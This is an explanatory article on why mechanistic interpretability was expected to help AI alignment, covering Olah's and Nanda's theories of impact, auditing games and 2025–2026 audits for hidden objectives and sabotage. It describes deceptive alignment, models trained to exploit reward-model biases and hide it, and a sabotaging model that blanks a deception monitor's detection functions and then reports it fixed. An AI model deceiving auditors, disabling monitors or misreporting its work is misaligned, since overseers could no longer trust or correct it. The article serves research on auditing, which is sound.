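# Why reverse engineering neural networks was expected to help AI alignment: the theories of impact of 2021 and 2022

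## What interpretability researchers could do in 2021, and what they hoped for

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. Neural networks are the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Engineers choose a network's general layout and a measure of success rather than writing the program line by line. An automatic process called training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program scores well. The people who build such a program usually cannot explain how it works.

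In 2021 and 2022, researchers worried about the risks of advanced AI wrote down how understanding AI systems better might lower those risks. They called each argument a theory of impact, meaning an account of the steps by which a line of research would reduce a risk. Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, collected about twenty of them in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). In a typical one, researchers examine a trained model to find out whether it is safe, and the developer releases it only if confident that it is.

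Most of these stories are about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a narrower version on the podcast The Inside View. He called it inner alignment, the problem of aligning a trained model with the objective its developers trained it on. Tests for failures cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. In the 2021 interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Olah, who led interpretability teams at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, gave this limitation as a main reason for looking inside models. A model might do the right thing for the wrong reasons, for example by helping people only because that happens to earn reward.

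The worst case of this is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it understands the training process and is playing along. It would then behave in tests as an aligned model would, and more tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two. Nanda said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that it may be quite hard to tell whether a capable system acts as it does because it is aligned or because it has learned to deceive.

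### Weights, activations and the comparison with source code

A neural network consists of layers of small units, or neurons. In the image models that researchers studied first, each neuron takes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ coming out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

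$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Training sets the network's parameters, which are the weights and the constants, and they stay fixed afterward. The outputs $a$ are called activations, and they change with the input. For example, a photo of a dog and a photo of a car pass through the same weights but produce different activations.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse engineer the algorithms a network has learned. Its practitioners compare this to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that people mostly can't read. A reverse engineer who has only the binary works back towards something like the source. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares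 a network's parameters to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and its activations to the computer's memory.

The number of possible inputs to a neural network grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody could understand a network by checking every input. Programmers have the same problem with ordinary programs and get around it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description, if someone can learn to read them. But a weight means nothing until one knows what the activations on either side of it represent, just as `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what `x` and `y` stand for. Olah concluded that splitting the activations into separately understandable pieces is arguably the central task.

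Those pieces are features. A feature is a property of the input, or a concept, that a network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. A feature can correspond to one neuron or to a direction, which is a weighted combination of several neurons. Olah was not happy with this definition because it leaves out any feature that humans have no word for. He suggested instead that features are whatever independent units the activations break down into. The question remains open, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) still called the notion "central yet elusive".

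A circuit is a group of connected features, and the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. If features are like the variables in a program, circuits are like the code that computes later variables from earlier ones.

The comparison with software is weaker than it looks in one respect. A binary is compiled from source code that somebody wrote, but in training, developers go directly from an objective to parameters, with "never anything like source code in the middle", as Olah noted in a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. It is therefore a hypothesis that networks contain a readable program to recover, and in 2021 the evidence for it came from a small number of worked examples.

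### The circuits known by early 2022

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has recalled that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were black boxes, and that Olah was among the first to try systematically to understand what happens inside them. The main early results concerned InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that after studying individual neurons for thousands of hours, they found the typical one understandable, and that the weights between neurons often formed a sensible algorithm.

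Their best-studied case was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. The team checked this interpretation in seven ways. They used an optimiser to generate the image that made a neuron fire most strongly, and the result showed curves. They looked at the real photographs that made it fire, and tested it on artificial curves they had drawn. When they rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. They then worked out the detection algorithm from the weights, and confirmed that later neurons used the output for tasks where curves matter, such as detecting circles. Finally, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their explanation of how it worked, and this version largely reproduced the original. The last check was demanding because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce a working detector.

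The team also found larger circuits. One detects dog heads and spans four layers. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each suppresses the other. The network then merges them into neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either direction. The team had not expected anything so orderly, because a cruder detector that looked for a jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been easy to learn.

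Some neurons respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to interpreting weights, because a connection between two neurons that each respond to five things amounts to 25 connections that researchers can't consider separately. Olah and colleagues attributed the problem to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

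The other weakness was limited coverage. The team said it had "only scratched the surface" of one vision model. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

Language models use a different design, the transformer, and interpretability work on it began later. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which is made of ordinary neurons. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) kept the analysis manageable by studying attention-only models with at most two layers. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had 96 layers, each with both kinds of block.

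Researchers could rewrite the mathematics of a model with one attention layer as a sum of separate paths from input to output, and read each path as a table. The tables described patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the current token B make C more likely to come next. The attention layer mostly copied, making tokens that had already appeared more likely to appear again.

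The tables also showed why the model makes a certain kind of mistake. It stores each three-way pattern as a product of two-way ones, roughly $f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$. The first factor determines how much the current token $b$ draws on the earlier token $a$, and the second determines what $a$ then adds to the prediction $c$. If a single attention head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The bug is trivial, but the researchers found its cause in the weights, and an outside observer would have struggled to guess it.

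Elhage and colleagues wrote that no mystery remained about the one-layer model's algorithm, but one of the tables alone had about 2.5 billion entries, so they understood the model the way one understands a very large database. With two layers they found something closer to a real algorithm, the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. They had little to report about MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and called this a major weakness of the work.

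### Hubinger's account of Olah's views

The hopes for this research were older than most of these results. Later lists drew on Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), written while Olah's group, the Clarity team, was at OpenAI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Nanda credited the post as the source of several of the arguments in the 2022 list. It opens with a warning that it is Hubinger's interpretation of Olah's views, though Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments. Olah also wanted to share the credit with a community of researchers around the online journal *Distill*.

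Hubinger gave four routes by which interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance. The first was auditing, in which developers examine a trained model before deploying it, and discard it and try again if it has learned something dangerous. Hubinger added that this works as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. The Clarity team was already practising auditing on networks that a colleague had secretly altered. The second route was deliberate design, in which engineers who understand why their models work use that understanding to build new ones, with less trial and error and a better idea of how they might fail. The third was feedback on process, in which developers reward a model in training for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer, much as teachers ask students to show their work. The fourth was the microscope, a model that people train in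 order to study what it has learned about the world, and never deploy to act. Olah thought microscopes unlikely to compete with AI systems that act for themselves, and placed most of his hope in the other three routes.

By 2021 Olah was describing hopes of varying ambition. The most ambitious was that people would understand everything inside a very powerful system and could be sure that nothing in it was unsafe. A more modest hope was that they would understand one part of it, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it was manipulating someone at that moment. More modest still was the hope that they would catch some problems some of the time, which would give them a chance to start over, or at least a sense of how common such problems were.

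### The bet on readable code

The top of that scale depends on very strong interpretability being possible at all. Hubinger singled out this claim as one of the biggest differences between Olah and others in AI safety. Olah pictured a sort of reverse compiler that would turn a network into code humans can understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but it would be faithful to the network, while much other interpretability work only approximated what a network does in particular cases.

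Wei Dai, a commenter, asked what "faithful" meant. In the same discussion, Gabriel Goh, a member of the Clarity team, suggested as a working definition that the readable version could replace the original with no loss of final accuracy, so weights that made no difference to accuracy could be removed. This seems reasonable for ordinary engineering but leaves a gap in the safety cases, since a behaviour that appears once in ten million inputs hardly affects measured accuracy, and a translation could omit it and still count as faithful. Ben Pace separately worried that it is typically very hard to make a codebase secure if nobody built security into it. Even after a perfect translation, somebody would have to check as much code as there is in an operating system.

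Olah's optimism rested mostly on past progress. Olah recalled that in 2013 many people thought it was impossible to really understand vision models, yet the work had kept advancing. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year after it appeared, was not persuaded that this progress would carry over to powerful systems. Researchers had found the published circuits by inspecting neurons and weights by hand, and Filan did not expect that method to scale. Filan also argued that a system may use concepts that are easy to understand and still be hard to interpret, a distinction that the optimistic case tends to blur. People understand each other's concepts well enough, for example, but neuroscientists still struggle to recover those concepts from the brain's wiring.

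In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said reverse engineering might scale because circuits contain recurring patterns, and understanding one pattern can simplify the job by an order of magnitude. He added that society might also pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough.

### Olah's curve

Olah had another reason to think the method would still work on larger models. Hubinger reported it as a hand-drawn graph of how interpretable models are as they grow more capable. Very simple models are easy to interpret; a linear regression, for example, is a short list of coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are confusing, and Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. The curve then rises again, because stronger models can express the real concepts. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret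 than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier. The curve rises until about human level, then falls as models move on to concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

If the curve is right, interpretability gets easier as AI approaches human ability, and stays useful up to AGI and a little beyond. Olah pictured a gradual decline after that. Asked about AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human, Olah guessed that it had abstractions no Go player would anticipate, but hoped that people could still grasp them with effort. Olah expected stronger systems to take increasingly more effort to understand. Hubinger suspected that the decline might not happen at all if the people reading the model had AI assistance.

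Researchers have since been able to test only the rising stretch, and the evidence is against it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) measured how well people could make sense of individual units in nine vision models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets helped. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was Olah's example of the upward trend, so that example may have been close to the peak.

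A defender of the curve could object that single units are the wrong thing to measure, since superposition might spread a clear concept across many of them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) partly addresses this objection. It applied sparse autoencoders, which separate features that share neurons, to six newer vision models, and asked people to predict where in an unfamiliar image a feature would respond and to describe what it stood for. Across 13,400 responses from 377 participants, a model's interpretability did not correlate with its performance. The four general-purpose models were consistently harder to interpret than the two trained on labelled images.

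## The lists of 2022: what they contained and how researchers rated the arguments

Hubinger's 2019 post recorded the hopes of Olah and the people around him. Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020), writing with Robert Kirk, asked which kinds of interpretability tool would help which alignment proposals, so that researchers could decide what to work on. By early 2022 Nanda was hearing many other accounts of how interpretability would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe), and he collected them.

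Nanda published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* on March 11, 2022, after one to three hours of writing. It has 19 numbered arguments, most only a sentence or two long. He presented them as scattered, early-stage thoughts and as his own opinion, not Anthropic's. He had not thought hard about the categories and expected he could shorten the list substantially with some effort. A month later Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, published *Another list of theories of impact for interpretability*.

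### The nineteen arguments

Several of Nanda's entries overlap. For example, "improving human feedback" and "informed oversight" both involve looking inside a model during training. Nanda listed them separately because informed oversight belongs to recursive schemes, in which a person consults the current model while overseeing its further training. Improving human feedback would also work for the language models of the day, which developers trained on people's ratings of their answers.

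One entry, "epistemic learned helplessness", describes no mechanism. In it, Nanda asked whether interpretability even needs a theory of impact, since it is hard to imagine a world where understanding black-box systems doesn't help.

The arguments fall into four groups, depending on whether the benefit comes from checking models, from shaping their training, from what people learn, or from how people then behave. Nanda did not sort the arguments, but the numbers in the first column are Nanda's.

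| No. | Argument | What somebody must be able to see | Who must act | Place in the group's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *Checking models* | | | |
| 3 | Auditing | Any misalignment in a finished model | The developer, by holding back a model that fails | 3rd |
| 4 | Auditing for deception | Signs of deception, perhaps from a sample of the model's parts | The developer, as above | 2nd |
| 18 | Intervening on training | Misalignment in a half-trained model, before it can hide | The developer, by stopping or changing the run | 6th |
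| 16 | Training AIs to interpret other AIs | The workings of models too complex for people to study unaided | Developers, with aligned AIs near human level | 9th |
| | *Shaping training* | | | |
| 7 | Improving human feedback | Whether the model did the right thing for the right reasons | The people who rate its behaviour | 8th |
| 8 | Informed oversight | Whether the model is still aligned at each step of a recursive scheme | The overseer at that step | 5th |
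| 9 | Tools in the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) | Misaligned reasoning, in a form that training can penalise | The developer's training team | 13th |
| 19 | Eliciting latent knowledge | The length of the shortest explanation of the model's behaviour | Researchers training a model to report what it knows | 10th |
| | *Gaining knowledge* | | | |
| 1 | Force multiplier on alignment research | Why a model gives a misaligned answer | Alignment researchers | 1st |
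| 2 | Better prediction of future systems | Principles that still hold as models grow | Researchers planning for later systems | 7th |
| 6 | Evidence for or against threat models | A real case of a failure that so far exists only in theory | Researchers, and the sceptics they hope to convince | 4th |
| 17 | Forecasting discontinuities | Signs of a sudden change in capability or alignment | Developers, before or during training | 11th |
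| 15 | Microscope AI | How a model does a complex task | People, by doing the task themselves | 17th |
| 14 | Epistemic learned helplessness | Nothing in particular | Nobody in particular | 15th |
| | *Changing conduct* | | | |
| 5 | Coordination and cooperation | Whether somebody else's system is safe | Rival developers | 19th |
| 10 | Norm setting | Whether a system does what its developer wants | Companies, as part of due diligence | 12th |
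| 11 | Regulation | How aligned a system is, by a test that a rule can refer to | Regulators and policymakers | 18th |
| 12 | Cultural shift towards understanding | How models fail | Machine learning researchers generally | 14th |
| 13 | Cultural shift towards admitting ignorance | How much about models nobody can explain | Machine learning researchers generally | 16th |

Nanda mostly wrote about what "we" could do, but the word refers to different people in different entries. The entry on auditing assumes that the people with the tools also control the release. In the entry on microscope AI, "we" are whoever needs the task done. Most of the arguments about checking and training could work inside a single company. The arguments about conduct depend on rivals, regulators or a whole research field changing what they do, which better tools alone would not bring about.

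The short entries could also be misread. One reader looked in the list for the idea that people could advance the sciences by extracting what models have learned, and did not find it. Nanda replied that he would class it under microscope AI. The reader thought that entry understated the idea, since it covers only training systems to do complex tasks and then doing the tasks ourselves.

### How a discussion group rated them

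Nanda recommended that readers quickly rate each argument on the list out of ten to find out what they believed. A small discussion group he had run did this, rating help to alignment research highest, followed by auditing for deception, auditing in general, and evidence about threat models, with coordination between developers last. Nanda called the ratings "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and said nobody should expect the participants to stand by them.

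The published order gives no scores, so small differences in rank may mean little, but the four ways of checking models clearly ranked above the five arguments about conduct. The ways of checking models came 2nd, 3rd, 6th and 9th, while none of the arguments about conduct came higher than 12th. The group may still have seen value in persuading people, because Nanda had put two further arguments that work by changing what people do under the fourth-placed entry, on evidence for threat models, and the group rated them as part of that entry. One was that a real example of a misaligned model could convince sceptics and draw more people into working on the problem. The other was that examples of models that seem aligned but are deceptive could make it easier to coordinate a slowdown.

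The order partly matches the one Hubinger had reported from Olah. Both have auditing near the top and the microscope near the bottom. Deliberate design, Olah's second choice, has no entry of its own in Nanda's list. The closest entry is the first cultural shift, which came 14th. It is the idea that a field that understands its models better also learns how they fail and how to avoid those failures.

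Auditing a finished model was the most controversial of the highly rated arguments. Nanda was much more excited about it than others in the discussion. He reasoned that a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented, so even one that deceives perfectly in its outputs might be easy to catch by examining its internals. He compared this to having one's mind read by sophisticated aliens, where a person who knew it was happening would still have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that the aliens' tools would miss. He doubted that a tool would keep working if used during training, because optimisation pressure might break it.

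Other participants held the reverse view. They thought deception might not be so hard to hide, because a model could make its plans in rare moments of deception and later follow them without thinking about them. They also had a reason to prefer using the tools in training. A sophisticated deceiver could fool the tools, but training might only be able to produce one by first producing an unsophisticated deceiver, which the tools could catch. If so, the tools could steer training away from deceptive models before any became sophisticated enough to fool them.

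Even so, "tools in the loss function" came 13th, while auditing came 3rd. Supporters of using interpretability in training may have given their high scores to similar entries, since informed oversight and intervening on training came 5th and 6th. Because the categories overlap so much, an argument's rank depends partly on how Nanda divided the list.

### What each argument asks of the tools

A score out of ten combines how much good would result if an argument were right with how likely it is to be right. *How interpretability can be impactful*, a survey from July 2022, took most of its arguments from Nanda's list and examined these questions separately. It covers how each benefit would come about, what else would have to happen in the world, what harm might follow, and what the tools would have to be able to do.

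The last of these is the survey's main addition. A tool may be comprehensive, able to check a property across the whole model (Hubinger called this worst-case transparency), or partial, covering only some of it. Tools also differ in the resources they need to run and in how much they reduce the model's performance. They differ in reliability too, which includes whether they work on different models and whether they still work when a model or the training process in effect undermines them.

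By these measures, the argument the group rated highest is also one of the least demanding. A tool that is neither powerful nor very reliable can still help alignment researchers if they learn something new about their models from it. They can use it separately from any commercial product, so it doesn't matter whether it would slow down or weaken one.

Evidence about threat models, which came 4th, also has fairly loose requirements. Researchers could look for deception in the simplest model capable of it, which may be worse at hiding it than the most advanced model available. But the model would have to be trained in the ordinary way. If researchers had altered the training or the architecture to make the model easier to interpret, sceptics could blame the alteration for the result.

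Auditing a finished model requires much better tools. They must be comprehensive, because any part of the model could be the source of misalignment, and almost perfectly reliable, because a deceptive model may be trying to pass the audit. Efficiency matters less, since developers need to run the tools only once, at the end of training. These requirements may help explain why auditing was both highly rated and controversial: it could directly prevent the deployment of a dangerous model, but only with tools far better than any that existed. Nanda listed auditing for deception separately, partly because he considered it "a much lower bar" than a full audit. He thought researchers might be able to do it by looking at random parts of a model and identifying the features and circuits there. He saw it as the argument for interpretability that would apply if the work turned out to be harder than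 he hoped.

Predicting future systems requires models to have properties that persist as they grow, and no tool can guarantee that they do. The survey's example is the scaling laws, which relate a model's average prediction error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. These laws hold across several orders of magnitude, but they do not predict when a particular ability will appear. Interpretability might help explain why the laws hold and where they stop holding. If researchers found similar laws for safety properties, they could anticipate problems in models not yet built, though the survey treats this as speculation.

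The arguments about conduct were rated low, perhaps because each depends on technical success followed by a political or commercial decision, whereas the top-rated argument requires only that some researchers find the tools useful. For interpretability to become a norm, the tools must be cheap and must not make products noticeably worse, or companies will sell models that nobody can interpret. Regulation requires cheap, comprehensive tools that work across many architectures, and designing the rules would still take a great deal of separate work. Coordination has similar requirements, and competing developers would also have to let each other inspect their systems.

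Nanda listed only benefits, but the survey also considers how some of the arguments could backfire. Better explanations of why models fail might advance AI capabilities more than alignment. Developers who could inspect each other's systems might learn that a race was close, and those with a chance of winning might then drop precautions.

Some entries had too little detail to assess. Nanda's 19th argument, which he credited to Tao Lin, was that researchers could reward a model during training if its behaviour had a short explanation. They hoped this would favour models that report what they know over models that simulate what a human would say. Four months later the survey's author knew of no public write-up of the idea and found it hard to analyse.

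Another approach was to imagine a breakthrough in interpretability and ask which plans for building safe AI it would make workable. The most ambitious breakthrough would be the ability to understand any neural network fully in a reasonably short time. Less ambitious ones would reveal only certain things, such as whether a model is pursuing an objective of its own. Interpretability is not a complete plan, because somebody still has to choose how to train the model and what to train it for, but many plans depend on it. All 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI that Hubinger compared in 2020 relied on transparency tools in some way. Most of the benefit in these imagined cases comes through inner alignment. Interpretability helps with choosing a good objective mostly indirectly. Some proposals have a promising objective but no way to confirm that the model adopted it, and better tools would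 make those proposals usable.

### Nanda's later view of the list

The list became a common reference for both supporters and critics of the field. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023) began as a critique of the list and grew into a broader one. Nanda later reviewed his own post and said he largely agreed with the replies to Segerie from two other safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. He thought he could have written a better and more robust post, and he considered some of the list's arguments much more important than others. But he was very satisfied with it for a few hours' work, and thought its main point, that interpretability can help in many different ways, was basically right.

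Nanda was less sure how much researchers should use such arguments in their daily work, and went back and forth on whether it was better to think about theories of impact or simply to do good science and pick up whatever useful results were within reach. He thought researchers should keep several theories in mind and not reason backwards from "a specific and fragile theory of change". A researcher who plans every project around one long chain of steps loses most of the work's value if a single step fails, while a basic finding about how models work could be useful under several of the 19 arguments.

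His own expectations had changed by July 2025, when he was running the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had given up hope of fully reverse engineering AI models and now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. The podcast's summary described this as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

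## Auditing a finished model before release

Auditing came third in the ratings by Nanda's discussion group, and it is the argument closest to ordinary product testing. If researchers find a flaw in the trained model, the developer repairs the model or trains a replacement, and the new version goes through the same inspection.

Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* compares auditing a model before release to a mulligan, a penalty-free second try at a bad shot in golf. If an audit finds a flaw, the developer loses the cost of a training run, but without the audit the developer may learn about the flaw only from the damage it does after release. Olah had in mind flaws such as a model pursuing a proxy, a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but later diverges from it. He also wanted developers to audit each model in a series of increasingly capable ones, so that they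 would find problems earlier than if they waited until just before release.

A developer can discard a model knowing only that something is wrong with it, but repairing it requires finding what caused the flaw and confirming that the flaw is gone. Hubinger pointed out in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) that even tools that reliably detect misalignment would not necessarily provide a reliable way to fix it. If a developer changes the training process until the tools no longer detect deception, the deception may be gone, or the resulting model may be deceptive in a way the tools can't detect.

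### What a failed audit is worth

Rohin Shah raised a different objection in a comment on Nanda's list, one that applies even if the tools work perfectly. If the audit shows that the model is fine, it would have been fine without the audit. If the audit shows that the model would kill everyone, the developer holds it back, but another developer destroys the world instead. Shah had in mind a developer trying the same approach without the tools or the care to use them, not a malicious rival.

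On this view, a model failing its audit helps mainly by giving people more time, and Shah thought this benefit depended on too many conditions. People must have been unsure about the danger beforehand, the audit must convince most of them, and the extra time must change the outcome. Using the tools in training requires only that the model would otherwise have become deceptive and that the tools prevent this. Shah accepted that a developer could do both, and that the number of conditions doesn't settle which use is better, because some conditions are much more likely than others. But if he had to rely on only one, he would choose training.

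In March 2023 Shah added a correction, saying the comment had understated the value of auditing. If rivals know that a developer audits its models deeply, they may worry less that it will release something dangerous, and so feel less need to race to beat it. Shah had no strong opinion about how large this effect would be. The correction weakens the first half of the objection, because an audit that finds nothing can still be useful if it reassures rivals.

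Another commenter questioned the idea of trying again. Unlike coin flips, successive attempts to build an advanced AI are not independent, because a developer who doesn't understand why the first model went wrong will probably make the second go wrong in the same way. The commenter concluded that auditing suits developers who are already confident in their methods and want quality control, which limits how often it would prevent harm.

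An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that 30% of the models a developer might train are bad, and that an audit catches 80% of the bad ones and never fails a good one. On each attempt, the developer releases a good model with probability 0.70 and a bad one with probability 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. In the remaining 24% of cases the audit catches a bad model and the developer starts again. If retries are independent, the share of eventual releases that are bad is

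$$\frac{0.06}{0.70 + 0.06} \approx 7.9\%$$

The developer needs only about 1.3 training runs per release, so the protection requires little extra training. Suppose instead that the flaw comes from the developer's whole approach, so that every retry has it, and that an audit that catches it once will catch it every time. The developer then releases a flawed model in 6% of cases, and in another 24% eventually gives up without releasing anything. If a rival releases an equally flawed model in that 24% of cases, the share that end in a flawed release returns to 30%.

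| Case | Good release | Bad release | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Audit, independent retries | 92.1% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Audit, same flaw in every retry | 70% | 6% | 24% |
| Same flaw, and a rival releases an equally flawed model | 70% | 30% (6% from the developer, 24% from the rival) | 0% |

The last row illustrates Shah's objection with numbers. The third row also holds only if the developer gives up when a model fails the audit. If the audit's misses are random, so that each new version of a flawed model has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance of a bad release rises to 0.30 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 20%, with up to five attempts. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes is then partly selecting for models that the audit can't read.

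For an audit to help, someone also has to act on the result. One later commenter on Nanda's list doubted that developers would take warnings seriously unless an audit found something like a workable plan to kill many people. Otherwise, they might ignore the warning or train the model against the audit tool until the warning went away.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October over concerns that its researchers raised during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal report carried in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do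 without checking back. The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting its own actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

OpenAI, a leading developer, held back a finished model because of test results, after a release date had been set. This was an easier decision than the one Shah described, since OpenAI still had the predecessor and nobody was suggesting that the new model would end the world. The case supports the claim that a failed check can stop a release. But the reasons Jain gave concern the model's behaviour, so the case isn't evidence that anyone had to look inside the model to find the fault.

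### The auditing game

The 80% in the example is made up, and a developer would need to know the real figure before relying on an audit. Olah's team at OpenAI had a way to measure it called the auditing game. One researcher secretly modifies a working network, for instance so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the modified network and has to work out exactly what was changed. The second researcher may use interpretability tools but may not look at examples that the network gets wrong.

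That last rule makes the game relevant to safety. The modified network still handles dogs and cats correctly and goes wrong only on a combination that a tester might never try. Anyone who happened to see a picture with that combination would spot the problem at once, but Olah's team wanted tools that would find it every time.

Hubinger proposed a version for language models in *Automating Auditing* (2021), written as a research plan for Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation. It has three players. The attacker changes a model so that it violates an agreed specification, and tries to plant the largest flaw that will escape notice. The auditor gets the modified model and describes the flaw as completely as possible. The judge knows everything that both of them do, and scores the description.

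Hubinger liked the auditing game because it has an adversary. A researcher exploring a model freely can pick the parts that are easiest to understand, as happened in most earlier work. Hubinger called this best-case transparency. An auditor needs worst-case transparency, meaning tools that cover the whole model, because an attacker will put the flaw wherever the tools are weakest.

One reader asked about false positives. If the specification is to complete text as an average person would, an auditor of GPT-3 will find countless failures that the attacker didn't cause. Hubinger agreed that this needed to be addressed and suggested several ways to do so. A real audit has the same problem but no judge who knows the answer. False alarms waste time and can also increase the share of bad releases. If the audit in the example above also failed 20% of good models, that share would rise from 7.9%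 to 9.7% under independent retries, because each discarded good model gives the developer another chance to train a bad one that passes.

The second stage of the plan was to automate the auditor. Researchers would collect a record of attacks and correct diagnoses, then train a language model on it until the model could examine another model and describe in words what was wrong. Hubinger thought even failure would be informative, because researchers would learn of a specific kind of attack that no auditor they could build would find. One reviewer liked the goal but thought it quite intractable with the AI of 2021.

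Hubinger was very pessimistic about detecting a deceptive model after training, and mainly wanted the game to teach researchers how to oversee models during training. But he noted that it would be equally useful to people who, like Olah, preferred to use interpretability tools as an independent check. The game would also let researchers compare methods, since an auditor could ignore the model's internals and run experiments on its behaviour. Hubinger compared this approach to cognitive science and interpretability to neuroscience. He expected behavioural tests to fall short, and thought the game was a good way to find out whether they would.

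### Anthropic's blind game of 2025

Researchers at Anthropic ran such a game with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025. They planted an objective rather than a single error. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers in place of human raters, and reward models have biases that a chatbot can learn to exploit. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing about fifty such biases, including giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, called this "a multi-month, somewhat difficult project" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

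Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. VentureBeat reported that three had its weights and a sample of its training data. This access is realistic for a developer auditing its own model, but outside auditors often have much less.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the experiment tried both behavioural and interpretability methods. One behavioural method was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, on the theory that it had been trained to conceal its biases only when writing as the assistant. This revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Having the model continue a text that described the assistant in the third person worked in 11.4%. Even low rates can be useful, because an auditor can draw thousands of samples and may need only a few good ones. The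 interpretability work used a sparse autoencoder trained partly on the invented documents, so it had already processed text describing the planted flaw. Anthropic later used methods from the game in audits of its commercial models.

By July 2025 Anthropic had also automated the auditor, which had looked intractable in 2021. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools that solved the same game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. The agent tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

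### Catching saboteurs in 2026

The players in these games knew there was something to find, which a real auditor doesn't know. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used five versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of which were not saboteurs. The other three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent put each model through a wide range of scenarios, producing about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

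The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the innocent models. The auditor would have tried hard to block a broad release of the saboteurs. The innocent models also showed some warning signs that a real audit would have followed up. In one incriminating transcript, a user asks a model to fix a crashing service that monitors AI systems for deception. The model changes the service's detection functions so that they return nothing, then reports that the service is fixed.

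Without the human auditor, the agent identified only one of the three sabotaging models. It had found clear evidence against the other two, and its notes on individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but that evidence was lost when the agent condensed thousands of transcripts into a summary and average scores. The models that did not sabotage made detection harder because they behaved more erratically than the models Anthropic sells. All three sabotaging models would have stood out on their scores against an ordinary production model. The human auditor found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

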